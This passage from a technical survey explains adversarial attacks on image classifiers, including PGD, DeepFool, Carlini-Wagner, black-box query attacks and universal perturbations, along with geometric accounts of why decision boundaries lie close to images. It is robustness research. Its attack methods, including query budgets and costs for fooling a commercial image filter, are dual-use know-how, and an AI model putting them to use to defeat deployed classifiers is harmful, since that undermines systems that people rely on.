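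From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on input gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does. The experiment only partly supports the conjecture, because restarting a gradient search cannot reveal maxima that gradient searches tend to miss. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved a weaker guarantee in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*. For a two-layer network with a quadratic loss, the search very probably reaches a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps, but that maximum may still be far below the highest loss within the budget.

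The number of steps matters most on networks that resist attack. Mądry and his co-authors trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and attacked it with a budget of eight brightness levels. Its accuracy was 87.3% without an attack, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On a similarly trained MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, 100 steps from one starting point left 91.8% accuracy, and using twenty starting points reduced it to 89.3%. So the network can classify an image correctly after one run and misclassify it after another, even when the final losses are close together.

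An evaluator must also choose the step size, and a poor choice makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes AutoAttack, a now widely used test of defences that combines four attacks, none of which requires the evaluator to choose such settings. Two of the four are versions of PGD.

### DeepFool

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The first paper on adversarial examples had the same goal, but DeepFool needs much less computation.

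For a linear classifier the answer is exact. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, with the boundary at f = 0. For a given L2 length, a perturbation changes the score most if it is parallel to w, so the attacker should choose r = s·w for some number s. The new score is f(x) + s‖w‖₂², and setting it to zero gives

r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

This moves x perpendicularly onto the boundary, a distance of |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

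For a network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of f at the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it calculates the distance to the linearised boundary with each other class and steps towards the nearest. The steps can end almost exactly on the true boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2% at the end. In the L-infinity version, each step is r = −f(x)·sign(w) / ‖w‖₁, a gradient-sign step just long enough to reach the linearised boundary.

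In the two-value example, DeepFool moves from (0, 0) to (1.25, 1.25), then to (1.73, 0.53) and (2.25, 0.50), where the lead is only 0.001. The perturbation is then 2.304 long, compared with about 2.295 for the shortest possible one, and extending it by the extra 2% takes it across the boundary. DeepFool takes the best step at each point without accounting for later steps, so it comes close to the minimum here but is not guaranteed to reach it.

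On real networks, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, its average perturbation had 0.19% of the L2 length of the image, against 4.7% for the gradient-sign method. This comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, because the gradient-sign method minimises a different norm and the researchers used one perturbation size for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool stopped as soon as it fooled the network on each image. When they measured both methods in the L-infinity norm, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gap shrank to a factor of two or three. The comparison with the first paper's L-BFGS search is fairer. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool found perturbations about a quarter shorter and took 0.22 seconds per image instead of more than 7.

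*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) uses DeepFool to estimate how far images lie from the decision boundary, because computing the exact distance is intractable. Any such estimate is an upper bound. Like DeepFool, the later attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) projects onto linearised boundaries, but it keeps drawing the search back towards the original image. It also adds random restarts, which help most against networks trained to be robust.

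### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also looked for the smallest perturbation, but accepted a much longer search to find it. Their L2 attack takes a target class t and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·h(x + δ)

h(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i. With κ = 0, h is the amount by which the target trails its strongest rival, and it is zero once the target leads. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target leads by κ, which gives a more confident wrong answer.

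They chose this margin loss after comparing seven candidates. Losses based on the target's probability worked badly, because softmax keeps that probability near zero until the target's logit is almost as large as the largest other logit. The loss is therefore nearly flat at the original image, and c has to be very large for the search to move. Closer to the boundary the loss becomes steep, and the same c makes it far outweigh the distance term. In one case the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. The target's logit rises almost linearly along the line between the two, so a single value of c can suit the whole search.

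In attacks on MNIST digits with randomly chosen target classes, one probability-based loss succeeded only 55% of the time. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, always succeeded but needed an average L2 distortion of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin loss. Cross-entropy also fails in untargeted attacks when a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient vanishes. This failure had made a defence called defensive distillation look effective.

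On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when the constant c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but distorted the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search of 20 rounds, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps, to find the smallest c that works. To keep the pixels valid, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimised w. Clipping the values instead can leave the search stuck where the gradient is zero.

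This form suits targeted attacks. The path to the target class may cross the regions of other classes, and h always compares the target with whichever other class currently scores highest. Once the target scores highest, h stops changing, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that the search then only reduces the distance. The attack also has no fixed budget, so it can use a larger perturbation when the target is hard to reach. On ImageNet it always succeeded, with an average L2 distance of 0.32 for untargeted attacks, 0.96 for random targets and 2.22 for the least likely class.

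The longer search also showed that DeepFool's upper bounds can be loose. DeepFool's average untargeted distance on ImageNet was 0.91, nearly three times that of the longer search. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.85, compared with 0.17 for the longer search.

The advantage of Carlini and Wagner's attack over simpler ones almost disappeared in the L-infinity norm. Gradient descent handles this norm badly because the norm penalises only the largest change, so the largest change can alternate between two pixels without either change shrinking much. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold in stages. Even so, their average perturbation for random CIFAR-10 targets was 0.013, against 0.014 for the much simpler iterated gradient-sign method. PGD with the margin loss left Mądry and his co-authors' robust CIFAR-10 network with 46.8% accuracy, compared with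 45.8% for PGD with cross-entropy.

### Averaging over random transformations

A perturbation tuned over many steps can depend on exact pixel values. Kurakin and his co-authors took adversarial images that had fooled the network with high confidence in digital form, at a perturbation budget of 16, then printed them on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. Printing and photographing restored the correct label for 5% of the one-step images, 60% of the iterated ones and 87.5% of those aimed at the least likely class.

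Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the changes in the optimisation. They called the method expectation over transformation. Let T be a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness. The attacker looks for the input x′ that maximises the average, over random draws of T, of

log P(t | T(x′)) − λ·d(T(x′), T(x))

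Here P(t | T(x′)) is the probability that the network gives the target class after the transformation, d measures the visible difference between the transformed images, and λ sets the weight of that difference. At each step the program draws a batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves along the average. A change that works only at one exact angle contributes little to that average, so the search favours changes that work across most angles.

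"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested 1,000 ImageNet images with random targets, drawing 1,000 combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise for each. The network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. For solid objects, the paper treated the rendering of a 3D model as the transformation and optimised the model's surface colours. In 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle from different viewpoints, the network gave the target label, "rifle", 82 times and "turtle" only twice. It gave a printed baseball its target label, "espresso", 59% of the time. The paper tested only these two physical objects, and the network recognised unaltered prints of both every time.

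Making an adversarial example robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. The same averaging works for any random change that an attacker can simulate, including the random resizing that a defence applies to its inputs and the echo of a room where a microphone records the sound.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker without the model's weights cannot compute a gradient, but can estimate one from the model's outputs. If the model returns scores, the attacker can query it once with a pixel's value raised slightly and once with it lowered by the same amount, then divide the difference in score by the difference between the two pixel values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculated that estimating a full gradient for Inception v3 this way would take 536,406 queries, two for each of its 268,203 input values. They therefore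 updated the image a few pixels at a time, starting with those likely to matter most.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. They drew random directions uⱼ, queried the model a short distance σ along each one and the same distance the opposite way, and combined the answers:

g ≈ (1/2nσ) Σⱼ [P(x + σuⱼ) − P(x − σuⱼ)]·uⱼ

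P is the probability of the target class, and n is the number of directions. Each direction gets a positive weight if it raises P and a negative weight if it lowers P. The estimate is rough when n is far smaller than the number of pixels, but PGD can make progress with any direction that increases P. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the attack made Inception v3 predict a randomly chosen target class for 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries.

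If the model returns only a label, most small changes to an image leave the output the same. Ilyas and his co-authors started from an image of the target class and gradually moved it towards the original. In place of the missing score, they used the share of slightly noisy copies that still received the target label. This attack succeeded on 90% of images but needed a median of 2.7 million queries. One commercial image filter charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the attack would cost about $6,500 per image, compared with $28 when scores are available.

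Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, needed far fewer queries because they asked their questions at the boundary, where the label is most informative. Their attack begins with any image that already has a wrong label and repeats these steps:

1. A binary search along the line to the original image finds a point almost on the boundary.
2. The attacker queries about 100 random points close by, and more in later rounds. Adding up the directions that give a wrong label and subtracting the others gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
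3. The attacker moves in that direction, further into the wrong class, and halves the step if the label reverts. The next binary search then starts from the new point.

An older method, Boundary Attack, also moved along the boundary by random trials, but discarded every trial that the network no longer misclassified. HopSkipJumpAttack uses those trials too. On a CIFAR-10 network, it reached a median untargeted L2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.78 for Boundary Attack, and 0.13 after 20,000 queries. Its binary search relies on consistent outputs, so *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers whose outputs vary at random.

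Targeted attacks on large images remained difficult. With random ImageNet targets, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance after 20,000 queries was 10.95. Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 0.96 on a different ImageNet network, to which it had full access.

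## How near and how curved the decision boundary is

In ordinary networks, the decision boundary lies very close to most images, but random noise many times larger than that distance usually doesn't change a correct label. These two facts are compatible if the boundary is nearly flat.

### Random directions and random subspaces

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance r from the image. The shortest route to it follows the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A random unit vector in d dimensions is almost at right angles to the normal. Its squared components add up to 1, so its component along the normal is typically about 1/√d. In a random direction, the image therefore has to move about √d × r to cross the boundary. The same factor of √d separated random from worst-case changes to a linear score. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*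 (2015) proved this gap for linear classifiers.

By the same reasoning, noise that changes every pixel value independently with standard deviation σ moves an image towards or away from a flat boundary by only about σ, however many pixels there are. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the predicted labels of ImageNet images with an average L2 distance of 0.32. Random noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.32, almost a third of the full pixel range, to move an image that far along the boundary's normal.

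Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to an attacker who is partly restricted. Chance picks a subspace of m dimensions, and the attacker then looks for the best perturbation inside it. They called this semi-random noise. On a flat boundary, the best choice is the projection of the normal onto the subspace. The projection of a unit vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace has a length of about √(m/d), so the attacker needs a perturbation of length

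√(d/m) × r

With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d it is the ordinary worst case. For an image of 150,528 values, the formula gives:

| Dimensions open to the attacker | Length needed, as a multiple of r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 388 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 1,505 (1%) | 10 |
| 37,632 (25%) | 2 |
| 150,528 (all) | 1 |

An attacker who can use only a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation just ten times as long, which may still be too faint to see. The figure for a single direction is a rough guide, because the component along the normal varies widely between random directions. In about half of them, the perturbation must be more than 1.5 times the length in the table.

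Fawzi and his co-authors illustrated the point with a subspace they chose rather than drew at random. It contained only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled within the image, and had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the full image space. A perturbation made of these words still changed a network's label to "pineapple", and the altered image looked the same as the original.

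### How flat is flat enough

Real networks have curved boundaries, so the formula needs a condition on the curvature. To define curvature, Fawzi and colleagues considered each point on the boundary between two classes and took the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature is κ = 1/R, where R is the smallest radius among all these balls. A flat boundary has zero curvature because balls of any size fit against it, and a spherical boundary of radius R has curvature 1/R.

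The condition matters because an image that moves within a random subspace travels almost parallel to the boundary. Over a distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about t²/2R. Since t is √(d/m) × r, the bend is about (d/m)r²/2R, and the formula holds only if the bend is small compared with r. The theorem requires R to be at least 5(d/m)r, times a constant close to 1 when m is large, which keeps the bend below about a tenth of r. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, R must be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction in a 150,528-value image, R must be more than 750,000 times that distance.

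Fawzi and his co-authors tested the formula on four networks, two trained on ImageNet, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images for each network. They drew a random subspace for each image and compared the length needed with √(d/m) × r. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with anywhere from 1% to all of the dimensions. Individual ratios varied most on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight. They found both the length needed and r with a method similar to DeepFool, so both are upper bounds, and the errors may partly cancel in the ratio.

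They plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary instead of measuring the curvature in the theorem, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Each slice contained the shortest perturbation and one random direction. The boundary looked nearly straight except at corners where the regions of several classes met. The theorem allows such corners because it limits only the curvature of the boundary between two classes at a time. The plots and the ratios are good evidence that the boundary is flat in most directions, but they give little evidence about rare directions of strong curvature, which a slice along a random direction is unlikely to include.

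### Why testing with noise misses the problem

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how often random noise should cross a flat boundary. If the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius ρ around the image, the probability is at most

½(1 − r²/ρ²)^(d/2)

For an image with 150,528 values, random noise up to ten times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation has a probability below 10⁻³²⁸ of crossing the decision boundary, so no practical number of random samples would reveal that the boundary is nearby.

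They then tried this on real networks. A gradient attack fooled ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, on 94.2% of images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, up to ten times as long as the successful attack, and only 2.5% of the images ever changed label. They also trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pair, about 90% of test images were vulnerable to attack. Random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack changed the label of 0.17% of those images, and perturbations up to ten times as long changed 41%.

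Although these networks withstand noise well, they fail more often than a flat boundary would allow. For CIFAR-10, if the boundary were flat, noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation would have at most about a one in ten million chance per sample of changing the label, so 2,000 samples should almost never change it. One possible reason for the failures is that the attack did not find the shortest perturbation. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations would only have to be about 1.6 times too long to account for the 41%. On ImageNet, they would have to be more than ten times too long, though only for the one image in forty that failed. The alternative is that the boundary bends towards some images.

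The result also suggests that training with random noise is a poor defence. Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with large random perturbations. Accuracy dropped considerably, but the networks remained about as easy to attack.

### One perturbation for most images

An adversarial perturbation computed for one image usually does little to another. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that an attacker can nevertheless find a single fixed perturbation that changes the label of most images. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and works through a set of training images:

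1. Add v to the next image. If the label has already changed, go on to the following one.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image across the boundary, and add it to v.
3. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation inside the budget.

The algorithm repeats the whole pass until v fools the network on a chosen share of the training images. It isn't designed to find the smallest universal perturbation, and it produces a different perturbation if the images are in a different order.

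The researchers computed the perturbations from 10,000 training images, about ten per ImageNet class, and tested them on all 50,000 validation images. With an L-infinity limit of 10 brightness steps, the perturbations changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of the validation images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. With an L2 limit of 2,000, about 4% of the L2 norm of an average image, the range was 82.0% to 90.3%. These rates include label changes on images that the network had already mislabelled. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed the label of over 30% of unseen images.

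Most of the altered images ended up with one of a few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors suspected that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one used to compute them, with fooling rates of 39% to 74%.

Retraining helped only a little. The researchers prepared ten universal perturbations for one network and trained it further on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. A new universal perturbation then fooled it on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before. When they repeated the procedure, the rate rose to 80.0%.

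Later methods build v differently. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes one that replaces the DeepFool step with PGD, and others that work without labels or even without training images.

### Shared normals

On one network, a universal perturbation with an L2 length of 2,000 fooled 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length fooled 10%. Random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to fool these networks. A fixed perturbation would need about the same length if the boundaries near different images were unrelated, because it would meet most of them at random angles. The universal perturbations were a tenth as long, which suggests that the boundaries are related.

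Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore looked for what the boundaries had in common. The smallest adversarial perturbation for an image is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it crosses, so its direction gives the normal there. They collected these normals for many images, scaled them to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix measure how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They fell off quickly, unlike those of random vectors, so most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. A random vector of length 2,000 in the span of the 100 directions with the largest singular values fooled the network on 38% of new images.

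A follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), quantifies this explanation. Suppose all the boundaries are flat and their normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. A random vector in that subspace then has a component of about 1/√m of its length along each normal, so a length of about √m × r, rather than √d × r, is enough to cross most of the boundaries. The vector may point away from the boundary for some images, so the guarantee is only that either adding or subtracting it changes the label.

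In a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the normals to the decision boundary span at most 999 dimensions, which gives a universal perturbation about 32 times as long as r. But in deep networks the normals usually span more dimensions than there are classes, so the bound is too loose to explain perturbations as small as those already found.

### Shared curvature

Their second explanation relies on boundaries that bend towards the image. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius R, and the image is inside it at a distance r from the edge. If the image moves at right angles to the shortest route to the edge, it reaches the boundary after √(2rR − r²), or about 14r when R = 100r. It would never reach a flat boundary in that direction. A perturbation that follows a direction of inward curvature can therefore succeed even if it has no component along the normal.

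Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors proved that small universal perturbations exist if many images share a subspace in which the boundary bends inwards along most directions. To look for such a subspace in LeNet, a small convolutional network, they averaged the second-derivative matrices that describe the boundary's curvature near each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. They then kept the directions with the largest inward curvature. Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, and were a fifth as long as random noise has to be to fool it on most of them. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

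This also helps to explain why retraining had so little effect. If almost any vector in the shared subspace works, a network that learns to resist ten of them is still vulnerable to the rest. There is less direct evidence for large networks. On ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed slices in which universal perturbations followed strongly curved directions, but they measured the 85% figure on LeNet.

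The definition with balls gives a single number for the whole boundary, so curvature in a particular direction needs a different definition. At a point on the boundary, the plane that contains the normal and one direction along the surface cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature in that direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits this curve at the point. It is positive if the boundary bows towards the image and negative if it bows away. The principal curvatures are the values along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of greatest curvature.

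Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, calculated the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two networks at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most were close to zero, but a few were large, with a skew towards negative values. The researchers then used 100 training images to find 200 directions in which the boundary tended to curve. Near unseen images, the boundary also curved strongly in the leading directions. Noise within the subspace spanned by the 200 directions caused many more errors than noise outside it. The part of an adversarial perturbation inside the subspace had 60% to 64% of the perturbation's length, compared with 25% for a random vector. The boundary can therefore curve slightly away from an image on average and still curve sharply towards it in the few directions that an attacker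 uses.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues examined the decision boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest adversarial perturbation, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all the previous ones, until they had 50. They did this for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one with adversarial training, which uses attacks on the network's current weights as training examples. They repeated the analysis on a larger architecture.

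An exact search of this kind on a linear classifier with ten classes would find at most nine directions. Each class has nine flat boundaries, one with every other class, and a perturbation perpendicular to all nine normals never changes the label. Paiton and his co-authors found 50 directions for every image. The extra ones must come from curvature or from small errors in the search, which leave later directions with a component along one of the normals.

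The distance grew slowly, with the largest increases in the first few directions. The table shows how many of the 100 images changed label when the attacker could use only the first direction or only the tenth.

| L2 budget | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
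| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, most images had to be moved between 0.1 and 0.25 in the tenth direction to cross the decision boundary, at most a few times the distance required in the first direction. If the boundary were flat, moving a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, across it in a random direction would take about 55 times the distance required in the first.

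The researchers also drew 100 random directions inside each subspace to see whether the boundary was as close between the 50 axes as along them. In most cases the distance changed smoothly, but in some it was much larger between the axes. They left out any direction in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, which removed up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The omitted directions probably have more distant boundaries, so the reported averages may be too low.

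This greedy search gives only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, because a better optimiser might find a shorter perturbation at any step. Each choice also restricts the later ones, so the 50 directions may not span the 50-dimensional subspace in which the boundary is closest. The researchers stopped at 50 to save computation, so 50 is not a count of all the directions that exist. They trained each CIFAR-10 network only once because five training runs on MNIST gave similar results. However, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of MNIST images, probably because most MNIST pixels are already at one end of the valid range.

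An earlier experiment also counts against the idea of isolated pockets. Fawzi and colleagues took pairs of inputs with the same predicted label and tried to join them by a chain of short straight lines that never left that label's region. They succeeded with all 1,000 pairs in each of three tests. In one test, each pair contained an ordinary image and an adversarial example. They checked each path only at sampled points, so they could have missed a very thin gap. But the adversarial examples appear to belong to the same large region as genuine members of the class they are mistaken for.

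### Curvature after adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the images, using the first ten directions for each. They gave both networks smooth activation functions, because a network of rectified linear units has a boundary made of flat pieces with no curvature except at the joints. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In the ordinary network, their average was slightly negative, and curvature was much stronger within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it, much more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. A check on the larger architecture gave similar results but covered only ten images.

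They also questioned the formulas in earlier work. On spheres, where the right answer is known, one published formula gave errors of several orders of magnitude. As printed, it does not scale the gradient to length 1 before using it to remove the component along the normal. A formula that includes the scaling had much smaller errors, equivalent to adding one extra zero to the principal curvatures, which would hardly matter for an image with thousands of values. The formula printed in the 2017 study of classification regions lacks the scaling, but the study's software may still have been correct. The new measurements agree with its main finding that a few directions are much more curved than the rest.

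These results partly support the linear explanation, because the boundary near most images is almost flat in nearly all directions. The directions in which it curves matter for universal perturbations, which a flat boundary only partly explains. The formula √(d/m) × r takes r as given, so it does not explain why r is so small.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, tested the role of curvature by changing it. They found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. They then trained networks with a penalty on that curvature instead of adversarial examples, and these networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. This is stronger evidence that curvature affects robustness than a correlation would be, although the curvature of the loss is not the same quantity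 as the curvature of the boundary. A loss that curves upwards can rise faster than a linear extrapolation from the original image, and the penalty limits that extra rise wherever the boundary lies.

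## Directions the training data leave unconstrained

Training images vary mainly in a small share of the directions in the input space, and training does little to control how a network responds to changes in the others. One group of explanations uses this to account for why the decision boundary is so close to most images.

### The data manifold

Choosing every pixel of an image at random almost always produces static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to match and edges continue for some distance, so photographs occupy only a tiny part of the input space. Researchers call this part the data manifold and picture it as a thin, curved sheet. An image on the sheet can change in a limited number of independent ways and still look natural, and any other change takes it off the manifold.

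Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, give a rough idea of how few dimensions the data manifold occupies. In CIFAR-10, 98 perpendicular directions out of 3,072 account for 90% of the variance, and 216 account for 95%. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training images, so two networks that agree on the manifold have the same loss and the same test accuracy, however much they differ elsewhere.

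Melamed and colleagues worked out what happens in the unused directions when a two-layer network trains on images that lie exactly in a flat subspace. The network's output is

N(x) = Σ uᵢ·max(0, wᵢ·x)

and training changes only the weight vectors wᵢ. For any training image x, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of x itself. Each update therefore adds some combination of training images to wᵢ, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. These leftover weights have no effect on images in the subspace, but they change the output as soon as a perturbation leaves it.

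Suppose the input has d dimensions, of which ℓ are perpendicular to the subspace, and k of the m neurons are active. With high probability, the output's slope in the perpendicular directions is at least √(kℓ/2md), so the network is more sensitive when the images vary in fewer directions. A second theorem shows that moving along a single perpendicular direction can change the label of every point in the subspace, although some points must move farther than others. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which limits the network to about eight neurons for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

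The same analysis suggests two remedies. Training can start from smaller random weights, or it can penalise the squared weights, which shrinks the leftover part a little at every step. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. The network became harder to attack in the perpendicular directions and when attacks were unrestricted, but attacks within the 32 dimensions were almost unaffected.

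### Boundary tilting

Real images vary slightly even in directions that contain hardly any of the variance, and training can use that variation. Tanay and Griffin analysed this case for linear classifiers. They started from the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and gives a new image the label of the closer average. Its boundary is halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them.

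A linear classifier's deviation angle δ is the angle between its weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. If the averages are a distance 2D apart and the boundary passes through their midpoint, each average lies D·cos δ from the boundary. This distance is greatest for the nearest-centroid classifier, where δ = 0, and approaches zero as δ approaches 90 degrees.

In an example problem with two classes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the class means are (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Within each class, both inputs are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for x₁ and only 0.01 for x₂. The nearest-centroid classifier uses the sign of x₁ alone. A tilted classifier uses the sign of x₁ + t·x₂, where the tilt t is the tangent of the deviation angle.

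| Tilt t | Deviation angle | Distance from class average to boundary | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 78.7° | 0.39 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 87.1° | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 89.4° | 0.02 | 7.9% |

With a tilt of 20, the boundary is twenty times closer than before, but the classifier makes only two more errors per thousand inputs. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary moves the point (−2, 0) to about (−1.995, 0.1). It hardly changes x₁, which carries the information about the class, but it shifts x₂ by ten standard deviations, well outside the range of natural data. Testing on natural data therefore reveals almost nothing about how close the boundary is.

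Training may produce such a tilt because it corrects a few awkward training examples. Suppose the first class includes the point (0.1, −0.01), which falls on the wrong side when t = 0. With t = 20, its score is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so it is classified correctly. This is overfitting, because the classifier relies on an accidental value of x₂ that doesn't help classify new data.

Tanay and Griffin derived a formula for the share of normally distributed data that changes label when a boundary tilts. If the variance in the direction of the tilt is a millionth of the variance in the original direction, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of the data.

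They then trained linear support vector machines on MNIST 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. The deviation angle was about 4 degrees under the strongest penalty and about 83 degrees under the weakest. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. With weak regularisation, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the adversarial perturbations changed from visible strokes to fine-grained noise like that in the panda example.

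Overfitting could create adversarial examples even in the half-noise images, the linear problem that originally had none. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new data. A regularised classifier deviated by only 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image, deviated by 87 degrees and changed its answer after a barely visible perturbation.

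They conjectured from this that deep networks are vulnerable because of a nonlinear form of the same overfitting, and that suitable regularisation might cure it. Their experiments show that such regularisation could be hard to find. When they rescaled every MNIST pixel to have the same variance before training, the best classifier had a test error of 1.2% but a deviation angle of about 86 degrees. The rescaling had magnified pixels that hardly vary, so a small weight on the rescaled value of such a pixel amounted to a large weight on its original value.

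*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) suggests that adversarial training works by removing the decision boundary's tilt. In a two-dimensional test, training against an attack turned the boundary back towards upright, and a stronger attack turned it further. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, Kim, Seo and Jeon used an image generator to approximate the data manifold. Adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks were closer to this approximate manifold than those for ordinary networks. This agrees with the conjecture, but the paper reports no measurement of tilt in the deep networks.

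### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a similar picture for nonlinear networks. The training images can be pictured as points on a horizontal sheet halfway up a room, with two classes arranged like the squares of a chessboard. In their simulation, the decision boundary was a nearly horizontal surface that stayed close to the whole sheet, passing just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. It did not form the vertical walls one might expect between the squares. An adversarial example is then a point slightly above or below the sheet.

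According to this model, the boundary first moves close to the manifold, usually within a few passes through the training data, and then slowly forms shallow dimples around the images. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's scores change steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, and Shamir and colleagues argue that they are easier to learn than a sharply bent boundary. This steepness also means that a tiny perpendicular step changes the label. Such a step does not point towards the other class, which would explain why perturbations look like noise.

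Shamir and colleagues could observe both phases directly only in two and three dimensions. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary. It fell over the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. This fits their model, but the distance would also fall if the network's scores simply became steeper.

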